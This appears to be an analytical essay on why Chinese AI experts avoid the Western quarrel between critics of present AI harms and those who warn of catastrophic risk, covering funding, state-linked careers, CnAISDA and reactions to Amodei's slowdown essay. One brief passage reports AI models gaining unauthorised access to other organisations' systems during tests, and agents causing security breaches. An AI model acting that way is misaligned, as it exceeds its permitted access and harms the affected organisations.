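Concordia AI describes itself as independent and says that no government or political group funds it. In 2024 it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It did not mention foundations, so it is unclear whether it has received any philanthropic money.

Foreign donors do pay for contact between China and the West. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, the adviser Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million to work on catastrophic risks in 2025. It has also funded efforts to get Americans and Chinese talking about AI and arms control. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to study for this kind of work apply to Coefficient Giving, among others. Its rough estimate, as of 2021, was that at most about a hundred people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between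 China and the West on AI safety. None of the grantees that Coefficient Giving names in its 2026 post is Chinese.

Getting money to researchers inside China has been harder, partly because of the law on overseas NGOs. The 2023 posts describe the only group in the country that their writer knew to be doing technical alignment research. Its founder was paying for everything personally and had not managed to get through Western non-profits' funding procedures. Someone from the group confirmed in a reply that lack of money was slowing its work. The writer suspected that Western donors and Chinese effective altruists each assumed the other had already contacted the group.

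The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA, the most prominent Chinese AI safety body, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Well-connected people then took up the cause, including Andrew Yao, the government adviser Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They already had positions and access to officials, so they did not need a donor to create a separate profession for them. They also took part in international discussions about advanced AI, some of which Western philanthropists had funded. Effective-altruist money may therefore have influenced Chinese thinking about catastrophic risks without creating a Chinese camp.

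### Did the money come before the quarrel?

Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, made the distraction argument in the *New York Times* in June 2016. Her article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", described how American courts used biased software and how women saw fewer online advertisements for highly paid jobs. Crawford wrote that warnings about AI by people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She argued that "this hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems" of AI.

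Open Philanthropy had barely begun to fund AI safety at the time. Its giving rose sharply only after the dispute over the pause letter, and its commitments for 2025 and 2026 together should come to about eight times the 2024 figure. It was not the letter's main backer either. Reuters described the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, as funded primarily by Musk's foundation. Effective-altruist funding therefore cannot have created the disagreement, since people can think discrimination more urgent than extinction regardless of who funds either cause.

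However, money of some kind was part of the complaint from the beginning. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, and Crawford's reference to "millions of dollars" shows that she had noticed. Effective-altruist donors probably gave one side of an existing disagreement more organisations and staff. Because those organisations had a common philosophy and overlapping donors, critics could treat them as a single opponent. American foundations did something similar for the critics on a smaller scale.

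The absence of effective-altruist money is therefore a weak explanation for China's lack of a public rivalry. Harms critics are hard to find in China, but effective altruists did little to organise them anywhere. China does have recognisable risk advocates, who emerged without much of the movement's money. If a shortage of philanthropy kept harms critics from forming a side in China, the missing donors were ones like the Ford Foundation, not Coefficient Giving.

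The absence of effective-altruist money could still matter indirectly, by removing a cause of resentment. Harms critics in America saw a rival field with large grants, a philosophy they found strange, and fellows in Congress, and this gave them a reason to attack people as well as ideas. In China, safety researchers such as Fu Jie were short of money, so others had little reason to envy them. But Chinese experts argued about priorities even without this funding, as their complaints about the enthusiasm for large language models show.

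Where an organisation's money comes from may also affect whom it can risk offending. An institute with a large grant from a donor who shares its views can keep working even if everyone else in the field is hostile to it. As a convener, Concordia AI needs goodwill from all sides. It says its safety forum at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai featured both Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a blueprint for protecting Americans from algorithmic discrimination and other present harms.

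### Japan as a comparison

If effective-altruist funding explains the quarrel, other countries that received little of it should not have the quarrel either. Japan is a useful test because it appears to have received little such funding for AI safety, yet it has a free press and its citizens can form associations without an official sponsor. No Japanese counterpart to the 2023 quarrel has come to light. Japanese officials also treat the two sets of concerns as one subject. The evaluation guide that Japan's AI Safety Institute published in 2024 includes fairness and privacy among the elements of AI safety.

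If Japan really has no such quarrel, a country does not need Chinese political controls to avoid one, and the case that effective-altruist funding matters becomes a little stronger, though still weak. Few people outside Japan follow its debates about AI, so an argument among Japanese academics on social media could easily escape foreign notice. Japan also has no company to match OpenAI or Anthropic, which gives its experts less to fight over at home. And the United States and Britain, where the quarrel is plainest, share a language, many donors and much of their press, so they provide little more than one example of what happens where that funding exists.

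## Do careers in state-linked institutes discourage public dispute?

Most prominent experts who write about AI in China work at state-linked institutes, meaning universities, academies, laboratories and think tanks that depend on the party-state for money, appointments or permission to operate. That dependence may give them good reason to be careful about whom they offend. They are rewarded for giving officials useful advice and gain little from fighting a colleague in public. This might be enough to keep critics of AI's present harms from quarrelling with those who warn of its catastrophic risks.

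### Who speaks and who employs them

In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for government-linked Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes. Leading figures at several of them have warned about extreme risks. Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory both have government backing, and Gao Wen's Peng Cheng Laboratory has close links to the Chinese military. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying are all at Tsinghua University, where the Communist Party's Central Committee has the final say over who becomes president or Party secretary. Zeng Yi works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

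People who study AI's present harms often have similar employers. The labour economist Cai Fang belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and so does Sun Ping, whose research on delivery riders informed the *Renwu* investigation.

Some institutes work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs a platform that tests AI models for gender bias and violent content. It also tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which Elmgren and Guest think may reflect worry about losing control of AI. A CAICT researcher who called either present harms or loss of control a distraction would be criticising part of their employer's testing platform.

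A few prominent people work outside state-linked institutes. Zhang Hongjiang, once a senior figure at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is now a partner at a venture capital firm. In September 2026, Zhang argued in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* that "more energy and resources" should go into testing models. Zhang wanted to take those resources from work on making models more capable, and did not mention research on bias or jobs. This is only one example, but if people without state salaries also avoid public dispute, those salaries cannot be the only reason for its absence.

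### How advice becomes an achievement

*Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities* (Kaiser, 2026) explains that every state-funded university in China has a president who runs it and a Party committee with the formal power to make decisions. The Party committee and its organisation department appoint deans and heads of department. Since 2017 each university has also been required to have a Party office that oversees its academics. Under recent rules, the most important criterion in annual appraisals is "ethics", which includes patriotism and support for the Party's leadership, and a bad result can block promotion. Kaiser warns that appraisers have discretion, so it is unclear how strict they are in practice.

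These rules punish disloyalty, and an argument over whether bias matters more than runaway AI need not involve any. The rewards for advising officials probably have more influence on how experts argue. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* describes them from interviews with six Party officials, nine scholars and three university administrators. An internal report (*neican*, 内参), a policy memo that officials read and nobody publishes, can help a career in four steps:

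1. A scholar writes a short report that describes a problem, suggests a solution and says who could act on it.
2. A think tank or local Party office sends the report to the Party's General Office in Beijing, which selects material for classified journals that senior leaders read.
3. A leader may write a comment on it, known as a *pishi* (批示). The comment might approve the proposal or tell particular officials to deal with the problem, and they must comply immediately.
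4. The scholar's employer counts the comment as an achievement. At some universities a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, is worth as much as an article in a leading social science journal.

Since 2014, a comment from a minister or someone more senior has allowed scholars to skip anonymous peer review when they apply to the National Social Science Fund. Since 2018, the education ministry has also considered such comments when choosing Changjiang Scholars, a prestigious national title. Some research organisations pay up to 100,000 yuan for a comment from the top leadership, while the average Chinese academic earned between 117,000 and 140,000 yuan in 2021.

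According to China Media Project's *Written Comments*, some universities and think tanks consider even a provincial leader's written comment as prestigious as a paper in a core journal.

Scholars have responded to these incentives, and Chinese universities went from submitting 8,878 such reports in 2012 to 44,874 in 2021. Officials adopted slightly under half of the reports submitted over the decade. Academics can gain further influence by taking administrative posts or joining committees. Kaiser cites a survey of 88 universities in which half the members of academic committees also held administrative posts. Kaiser thinks this combination appeals to academics because it brings prestige, security and more power than research alone.

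There is also statistical evidence that Chinese academics adapt to their superiors. *Political Pressure and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2021) compares the publications of researchers at 109 leading Chinese universities with those of their leaders. Researchers began to move towards a new leader's subjects after that leader took office, but not before. The study covers choice of research topic rather than public criticism, but someone who would change topic to suit a superior would probably also avoid a public dispute that might annoy one.

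### Why the system favours advice over attacks

The General Office wants practical proposals on urgent matters that already interest the leaders, so an attack on a colleague's priorities makes a poor internal report. Officials could act on a plan for auditing hiring software or for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, but not on an essay arguing that fears of extinction are overblown.

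A scholar who thinks money is going to the wrong risk can also say so more effectively in a report to officials than in a newspaper. The official who reads it may control the money, and the colleague who would lose it may never find out. So the system may hide disputes without making them rarer. Because the reports and leaders' comments are confidential, outsiders cannot count how many contain arguments for putting one AI risk ahead of another.

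Local officials have an interest in the scholars who write for them because they gain *mianzi* (面子), or face, when leaders in Beijing notice a report from their area. They would presumably be less willing to support a scholar known for feuding in public, although none of the interviewees is quoted on that point. According to *China’s think tanks overflow, but most still think what they’re told*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, researchers at government think tanks hold bureaucratic ranks and tend to guess what leaders want before reaching their conclusions.

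Zhou's *Chinese universities encourage professors, students to post online content* reported that some universities also rewarded writing for the public, giving online articles that promoted "socialist values" the same credit as academic papers.

The incentives are better documented in the humanities and social sciences, the fields covered by the figures on internal reports and by the fund that waives peer review. Computer scientists such as Yao and Zeng presumably depend more on technical papers and science grants. Leaders' comments therefore do more to explain the caution of sociologists, economists and lawyers, the most likely critics of AI's present harms, than the caution of the leading risk advocates. Kaiser also finds that political control has restricted research and teaching more directly in the humanities and social sciences, while science and technology have received more support.

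Scholars still compete in the open when they have something constructive to offer. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) compares draft AI laws by three groups of legal academics, who disagree about who should pay when AI causes harm:

- The China University of Political Science and Law would make the provider of a large model fully liable, alongside the businesses using it, if the provider knew or should have known about misuse.
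- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would make providers prove that they were not at fault.
- Nanjing University would divide liability among everyone involved according to their fault, control and contribution to the harm.

Drafting a proposed law can greatly increase an expert's influence. In 2019 Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led an expert draft of a privacy law, then took part in the whole process that produced the official law of 2021. The three groups compete to influence the same legislators by writing better clauses, which is a reasonable way to win an argument in a system where officials make the decisions.

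### Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and jobs that cover both concerns

Zeng Yi holds posts that in the West would be divided between the two camps. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, Zeng runs both the Chinese Academy of Sciences' International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment means keeping AI aligned with human aims even when it is far more capable than people. Zeng is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and sits on a national AI governance committee and the AI subcommittee of a national ethics committee.

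Zeng's warning to the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 combined the two concerns in an unusual way. In the full text (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, 2023), Zeng said that current AI has no real understanding and so is not truly intelligent. He objected to chatbots that write "I think" as though there were a person inside. Emily Bender and other Western harms critics make much the same points, usually to cast doubt on talk of superintelligence. Zeng used them to explain why people should never trust AI with decisions about killing or nuclear weapons.

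He then gave two reasons to fear extinction. In the short term, people have not learned to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and doing so might take decades. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, published the speech the next day.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar, has even better government connections. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and, according to the University of Hong Kong, is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. The institute's page *XUE Lan* also lists him as convener of the State Council committee that reviews public administration as an academic discipline. A younger scholar in that field would have an obvious reason not to accuse him of worrying about the wrong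 risks.

Xue's public statements vary with the audience. On 29 April 2026, he and Zeng joined two Western scientists for a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the United States Capitol. Responsible Statecraft reported that Xue complained there that the world had been "not very effective" in dealing with threats from AI, including both existential risks and rapid job losses. In a speech at Tsinghua published that July, he focused on why companies and public services were slow to make good use of AI. Pekingnology's translation of the speech, *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), includes remarks on fairness, legal liability and human control, but Xue presented these largely as conditions for wider adoption, much as cars had needed roads and traffic laws.

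He also puts people with different worries on the same stage. In November 2025 Xue chaired the main session of a forum in Melbourne that Tsinghua co-hosted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of accidents on the scale of Chernobyl. Jeannie Paterson, an Australian law professor, called for attention to the "real and present risks", such as harm to young people's mental health and disruption at work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) mentions no clash between them, although a host would be unlikely to dwell on one in a report of its own event.

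If Zeng or Xue called either concern a distraction, he would undermine part of his own job. This gives both men a good reason not to start a quarrel, but it doesn't explain why their jobs are so broad. Officials put bias and loss of control on the same list of risks, so they may have wanted advisers who could cover the whole list. Zeng's broad job also doesn't stop other people from complaining that he spends too much time on superintelligence.

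### How CnAISDA came about

The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a useful case because several institutes seem to have wanted the role of national institute. According to Singer and colleagues, the idea of such an institute came from abroad. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed international statements on the risk of extinction from AI. That November China attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes. A Chinese counterpart would have given Chinese experts a clear place in the international discussion.

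The idea of a national institute had to fit Chinese politics, which put economic growth first. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised it. In July the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not specify which risks it meant, but supporters of an institute could now present it as a way to carry out Party policy.

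Several groups then appeared to bid for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites went up claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations describing a national network for AI development and safety research. Singer and colleagues say the people involved seemed to be debating who should lead the institute and what form it should take, but outsiders heard mainly rumours of this.

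CnAISDA, which debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The government avoided choosing one winner among them, though the association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In June 2025 the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models, as the British institute did, or impose safety requirements that might slow Chinese companies down.

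Even the name reflects the compromise with growth, since the English version puts "safety" before "development" and the Chinese version reverses the order. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, is a surprising choice because it has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to speak for development.

Experts at state-linked institutes therefore competed for a valuable position without attacking each other in public, and they had much less reason to start once a network had room for most of them. However, most of the competitors were worried about advanced AI, so they were competing within one group rather than against critics of present harms. When Fu Ying announced the association in a Hong Kong newspaper, the expert she openly disagreed with was a foreigner, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. He had warned about open-source AI, and she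 argued that it makes problems easier to detect.

### The dispute over a particle collider

In 2016 Chinese scientists argued in public about whether an ambitious long-term project should take money from present needs. The Institute of High Energy Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted to build the world's biggest particle collider. It would produce large numbers of Higgs bosons, first discovered in Europe in 2012, so that physicists could study them much more precisely. The mathematician Yau Shing-Tung promoted the project in a book and at a conference in Beijing. Yang Chen-Ning, who shared the 1957 Nobel Prize in Physics, replied that September in the online magazine *The Intellectual*.

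Pekingnology's *Yang Zhenning passes away* (2025) includes a translation of Yang's article opposing a particle collider. He expected it to cost at least $20 billion and called such projects a bottomless pit, citing one that the United States had abandoned after spending about $3 billion. China still had hundreds of millions of farmers and migrant workers, he wrote, and urgent problems in health, education and the environment. He argued that a collider would help with none of these and would take money from other sciences. He called the particles that some physicists hoped to find "a speculation built upon speculation". Yang also expected foreigners to dominate the work, and asked whether anyone who won a Nobel Prize for it would be Chinese.

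Yang's argument about the collider identified a limited budget, a speculative project and the people who would lose out. The same argument applied to research on superintelligence is the distraction argument in its strongest form.

Wang Yifang, the institute's director, answered within 24 hours. According to *Debate over Chinese Supercollider Goes Open* (Xin, 2016), Wang disputed Yang's points one by one and put the cost at about 40 billion yuan, or $6 billion, with foreign partners paying 30 per cent. "I respect Professor Yang, but I respect science and rationality more," he wrote. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, printed a version of the reply as *There are good reasons to build a supercollider* (Wang and Chen, 2016). Xin's article appeared in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' official bulletin, so the academy itself publicized the dispute between its scientists.

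The argument did Wang no obvious harm. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *More Efforts, Investment Needed to Promote Development of Basic Research* (2024) shows that he was still director in March 2024 and also a member of China's national legislature. But CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) reported that the collider would not be in the national plan for 2026–2030. Wang hoped to try again in 2030, unless Europe approved a similar machine first.

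### What made that argument possible

Yang was 93 and had won almost every honour in physics, so he had no promotion or grant to lose. A more junior researcher at Wang's institute told Xin that some older physicists "never hide their objection", but insisted on anonymity.

Wang was running a state institute that depended on official approval, so seniority does not explain why he was willing to argue in public. His career gave him a reason to do so, because Yang was trying to stop the institute's most important project. State employment can therefore encourage a public dispute when an institute's budget is at stake and its director is expected to defend it.

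The government was also undecided. The state's economic planners had rejected a proposal for preliminary research on the collider, while the science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences supported the work, so physicists on either side had some part of the state that agreed with them. The question was easy to argue about because it was whether to fund one machine.

Xin's article called such a tit-for-tat argument "a rare thing in China", which supports the general claim that Chinese scientists avoid them. But the rewards for internal reports and leaders' comments already existed in 2016 and did not prevent this dispute. Universities have since supervised their academics more closely, so a similar dispute might be harder to start today.

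AI meets some of these conditions. Andrew Yao, who has a Turing Award and a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping, speaks bluntly. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". The government has promised to deal with many risks but has not settled how much to spend on each, which leaves room for argument.

AI has no equivalent of the collider. No known Chinese proposal would spend billions of dollars on preventing an AI catastrophe, and CnAISDA apparently began without a budget. Eminent sociologists and economists have therefore had no project large enough to call a bottomless pit. If the government did propose an enormous laboratory for controlling superintelligence, someone would quite likely object publicly, as Yang did, and the laboratory's director would probably answer, though this is a guess.

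### How different are Western careers?

Academics in the United States and Britain also need grants, promotions and the goodwill of colleagues who review their work. Kaiser notes that managing universities by rankings and publication counts has eroded academic freedom outside China too. Western AI safety and ethics researchers also seldom attack each other's fields in their papers.

AI researchers in the United States have a wider choice of employers and funders than those in China. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she had resigned. A year later she opened her own institute with money from foundations. In China, the Party and the government control most research funding, academic publishing and national titles, so a scholar who falls out with one part of the system may struggle to find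 support elsewhere.

Dispute is difficult but possible, and losing a struggle inside a Chinese university need not end a career, as Zhao Dingxin's case shows. Zhao, who headed the sociology department at Zhejiang University, preferred a few good papers to many mediocre ones. The department then received a disappointing official rating, and in March 2024 Zhao resigned after a Party official announced a new working group without him. He continued to run another institute at the same university. His case was about output, however, not public criticism.

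Western organisations also define their work more narrowly than Chinese ones. Gebru's institute, for example, concentrates on present harms, and Resolution on alignment. Their staff have a professional interest in persuading donors and politicians that their problem is the neglected one. Zeng Yi, by contrast, can apply for funding to work on either problem, and few prominent jobs in China depend on one concern taking priority over the other.

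## Do views of America and optimism about AI explain it better?

Chinese experts might not criticize each other for reasons that have little to do with political control. Perhaps they are suspicious of Americans rather than of each other, or perhaps so few people in China are alarmed about advanced AI that nobody thinks them worth attacking. Surveys also suggest that the Chinese public is far more hopeful about AI than the American public, so few people there might listen to either kind of warning.

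### The reaction to Amodei's September essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. An employee had recently quit Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call.

Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to America and the world. He thought democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

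Chinese officials responded to the essay on Monday 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder AI governance, as Chen reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan said the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

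The *Global Times* found experts who agreed with the ministries. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its access to chips and keep it further behind. Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's models.

Two days later, other experts told the newspaper that Americans who rejected a slowdown also wanted to contain China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that officials in the United States wanted to preserve American dominance, while the companies wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for firms whose huge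 investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

The complaint about unequal terms is fair. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026) ("China has no time for AI panic"), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Lin that the proposal looks hypocritical from China because the export controls Amodei supports are already holding the country back.

The claim about motives is weaker, since Amodei could sincerely fear both runaway AI and a Chinese lead. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that political analysts in Beijing often miss such convictions because they look for explanations in balance sheets and opinion polls. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and thinks AI may bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to dominate it. The man found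 this almost too simple to believe.

### The distraction argument with an American target

Some of the Chinese criticism closely resembles what American harms critics said about the 2023 pause letter. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an essay in the newsletter China Tech Bite, Zhou (2026) argues that the American debate is really a contest over who may define danger and write the rules. Amodei had proposed in an essay of his own that outside evaluators be placed in laboratories and that antitrust law be relaxed for some safety discussions between companies. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work.

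Zhou thought the laboratories were now building the technology, explaining its dangers and helping to design their own supervision. Zhou also looked at who funded the warnings. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety, took part in a funding round for Anthropic in 2021. But Zhou was just as suspicious of people who dismissed the warnings. Jensen Huang, who mocked the warnings, runs the chip company Nvidia, which had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres.

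This is close to one premise of the distraction argument, that technology executives use talk of catastrophe to dominate policy and regulate themselves. But Zhou complains that the public has no say, whereas Western critics of AI's present harms often spoke for particular groups, such as workers or people treated unfairly by biased software.

A year earlier, Dong had similarly written that the American emphasis on existential risk presents US technology giants as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

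In Chen's report, Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, said that containing China was taking up more and more of Washington's attention, so that "safety, governance and long-term risks" might be pushed aside. He was using the idea of distraction to defend work on long-term risks, which a Western harms critic would have called the distraction.

The angriest attack came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On 13 September Liu wrote on a personal blog that within a year AI would probably match his skill at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast. He saw no point in slowing down, because other companies would develop the same models and end his career anyway. He also feared that a few companies would control the best AI and everyone else would have only feeble versions. Harms critics typically worry about lost jobs and concentrated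 power too, but Liu blamed Anthropic. He wrote that its control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

The post went viral. According to Zhang, most readers who commented on it supported Liu, and some called Amodei's warnings tired alarmism.

These attacks could help to prevent public conflict between the two groups of Chinese experts, because both can agree with them. Ng and Xiao Qian, who were among those explaining or criticising Amodei's position, work for organisations that take catastrophic risk seriously. Amodei is also an easier target than Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao, because the accusation that a warning about AI is also an advertisement for it is much more plausible against someone who sells AI than against a professor.

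Political control still affects whom people can attack. In the same post, Liu broke off a passage about AI and communism because he worried that censors would block it. The comparison with Hitler was still online five days later, and the state-owned business outlet Yicai had covered the post sympathetically. Chinese researchers may sincerely distrust Anthropic, but it is also safer for them to say so than to criticise many things in China.

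### How recent is the distrust?

Distrust of America cannot explain why there was no quarrel in 2023. Zeng Yi and other Chinese scientists signed the pause letter that year, and the Chinese practitioners who said it spread fear did not start a lasting dispute with them.

Chinese readers were still receptive to American warnings in early 2026. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays about advanced AI. One was an earlier essay by Amodei, published in January. In 85 per cent of the sources, the writers took no position for or against what they described. A popular WeChat account, AI Era, even called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

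Readers may have liked Amodei partly because they had not seen what he wrote about China. All four essays discussed competition between America and China at length, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, and only 18 per cent did for Amodei's January essay. A financial news service translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. In September, by contrast, state media concentrated on his proposals to restrict China.

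The *Global Times* also covered some American warnings without treating them as a plot. Two days before Amodei's September essay, it reported three Anthropic researchers' fears that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that their warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. So the anger seems to have come mostly from the demand that China stay behind, and much less from the idea that AI is dangerous.

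Distrust of America could even have started a quarrel inside China, because a nationalist could accuse Zeng or Yao of spreading American propaganda. Risk advocates may now choose their words more carefully to avoid this. But nobody prominent is known to have made the accusation, and the speakers at the Hong Kong forum in December again criticised the heads of American companies.

### Too far behind to be frightened

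Many American risk advocates work at the companies that build the most advanced models. More than a thousand people signed a statement supporting Amodei's idea of pacing AI development. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the signatories came from nearly all the leading companies in Silicon Valley. If Chinese engineers have less reason to be alarmed, China's risk advocates may be too few to provoke organised opposition.

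Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a possible reason why Chinese engineers might be calmer when he told reporters in Shanghai in September that American developers might be able to "feel" risks that Chinese developers could not yet perceive. American companies have far more computing power, and perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. According to Stan's *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026), Xu concluded that Chinese companies might need to develop AI faster until they could feel the risks too, although he also wanted to balance development with managing risk.

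Xu's conclusion is odd, because wanting to see a danger better isn't normally a reason to move towards it faster. Xu also has a commercial reason to want faster development, since Huawei sells AI chips. But Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, accepts his premise that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things.

American companies had been reporting trouble. OpenAI announced on 1 September that one of its models had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 9 September Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during tests. The Chinese engineers and safety specialists who spoke to Lin knew about existential risks, but they regarded loss of control as an American problem for now and were far more concerned with catching up.

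However, Lin also reports that AI agents from leading Chinese laboratories, as well as American ones, had caused security breaches in the previous two months.

Xu's account, that Chinese models are too weak to reveal the dangers American models do, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Americans want a slowdown because China is catching up. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The two claims could both be true only if American companies have much stronger models that they have not released.

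The English-speaking quarrel began before laboratories had observed dangerous behaviour. Kate Crawford complained about warnings of superintelligence in 2016, when the most advanced systems were far weaker than today's Chinese models. Zeng and Yao have also warned of catastrophe without working at an American company.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, offers another reason why few Chinese engineers sound alarmed. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he says that Chinese companies are more serious about building human-level AI than most people believe. He says they expect American laboratories to do the hard work on alignment and security, and plan to build on the results. If he is right, safety work at Chinese companies could remain limited even after their models catch up.

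### A more hopeful public

The Chinese public appears to be among the most optimistic in the world about AI. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents and fewer than 45 per cent of Americans think AI does more good than harm. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

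People in China have practical reasons to be hopeful about AI. Most leading Chinese models are free to use, and companies have built AI assistants into popular map and shopping apps. Medical chatbots help people avoid long queues at hospitals. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told The New York Times that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote by comparison.

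Public optimism about AI could make a rivalry less likely by leaving the two sides less attention to compete for. In America, both harms critics and risk advocates can turn public anxiety into news coverage and pressure on politicians. In China, experts who warn about AI have a less receptive audience.

But public optimism can't explain much by itself. The English-language quarrel was mostly between researchers, who can disagree about priorities without an anxious public. Optimism should also reduce complaints about AI in general, yet Chinese experts make plenty of them in public, just not about whether present harms or catastrophic risks deserve more attention.

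### What elite students worry about

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 of its students and 510 at Tsinghua University, and the Jamestown Foundation published the results. Of these students, 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5 per cent believed that the harm could be greater. Even so, 85.3 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI.

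The researchers also asked the students to rank seven concerns about AI. Combining all the rankings gave this order:

1. Surveillance
2. Misinformation
3. Existential risk
4. Political tension
5. Inequality of wealth
6. Bias, for example by race, age or gender
7. The welfare of AI systems themselves

Surveillance also received the most first-place votes, 26.6 per cent, followed by existential risk. On average, the students ranked one typical concern of harms critics at the top and another near the bottom, with existential risk between them. This doesn't look like two camps, but the average ranking might look much the same if some students cared only about existential risk and others only about surveillance.

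On a separate question about what might cause human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. 17.3 per cent agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 63.7 per cent disagreed. In an American poll with a similar question, 44 per cent thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction.

That difference fits the idea that concern about existential risk has less support in China. But in another poll, American adults also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. And 72 per cent of Americans said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, compared with 49 per cent of the Chinese students. So the American rivalry evidently did not depend on widespread public alarm about AI.

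The students are not typical of China. They volunteered through online forums open only to their universities, and the researchers paid them 3 to 20 yuan each. They answered before the dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan drew attention to job losses. Their views matter mainly because many graduates of these two universities go on to influential careers.

### The last bus

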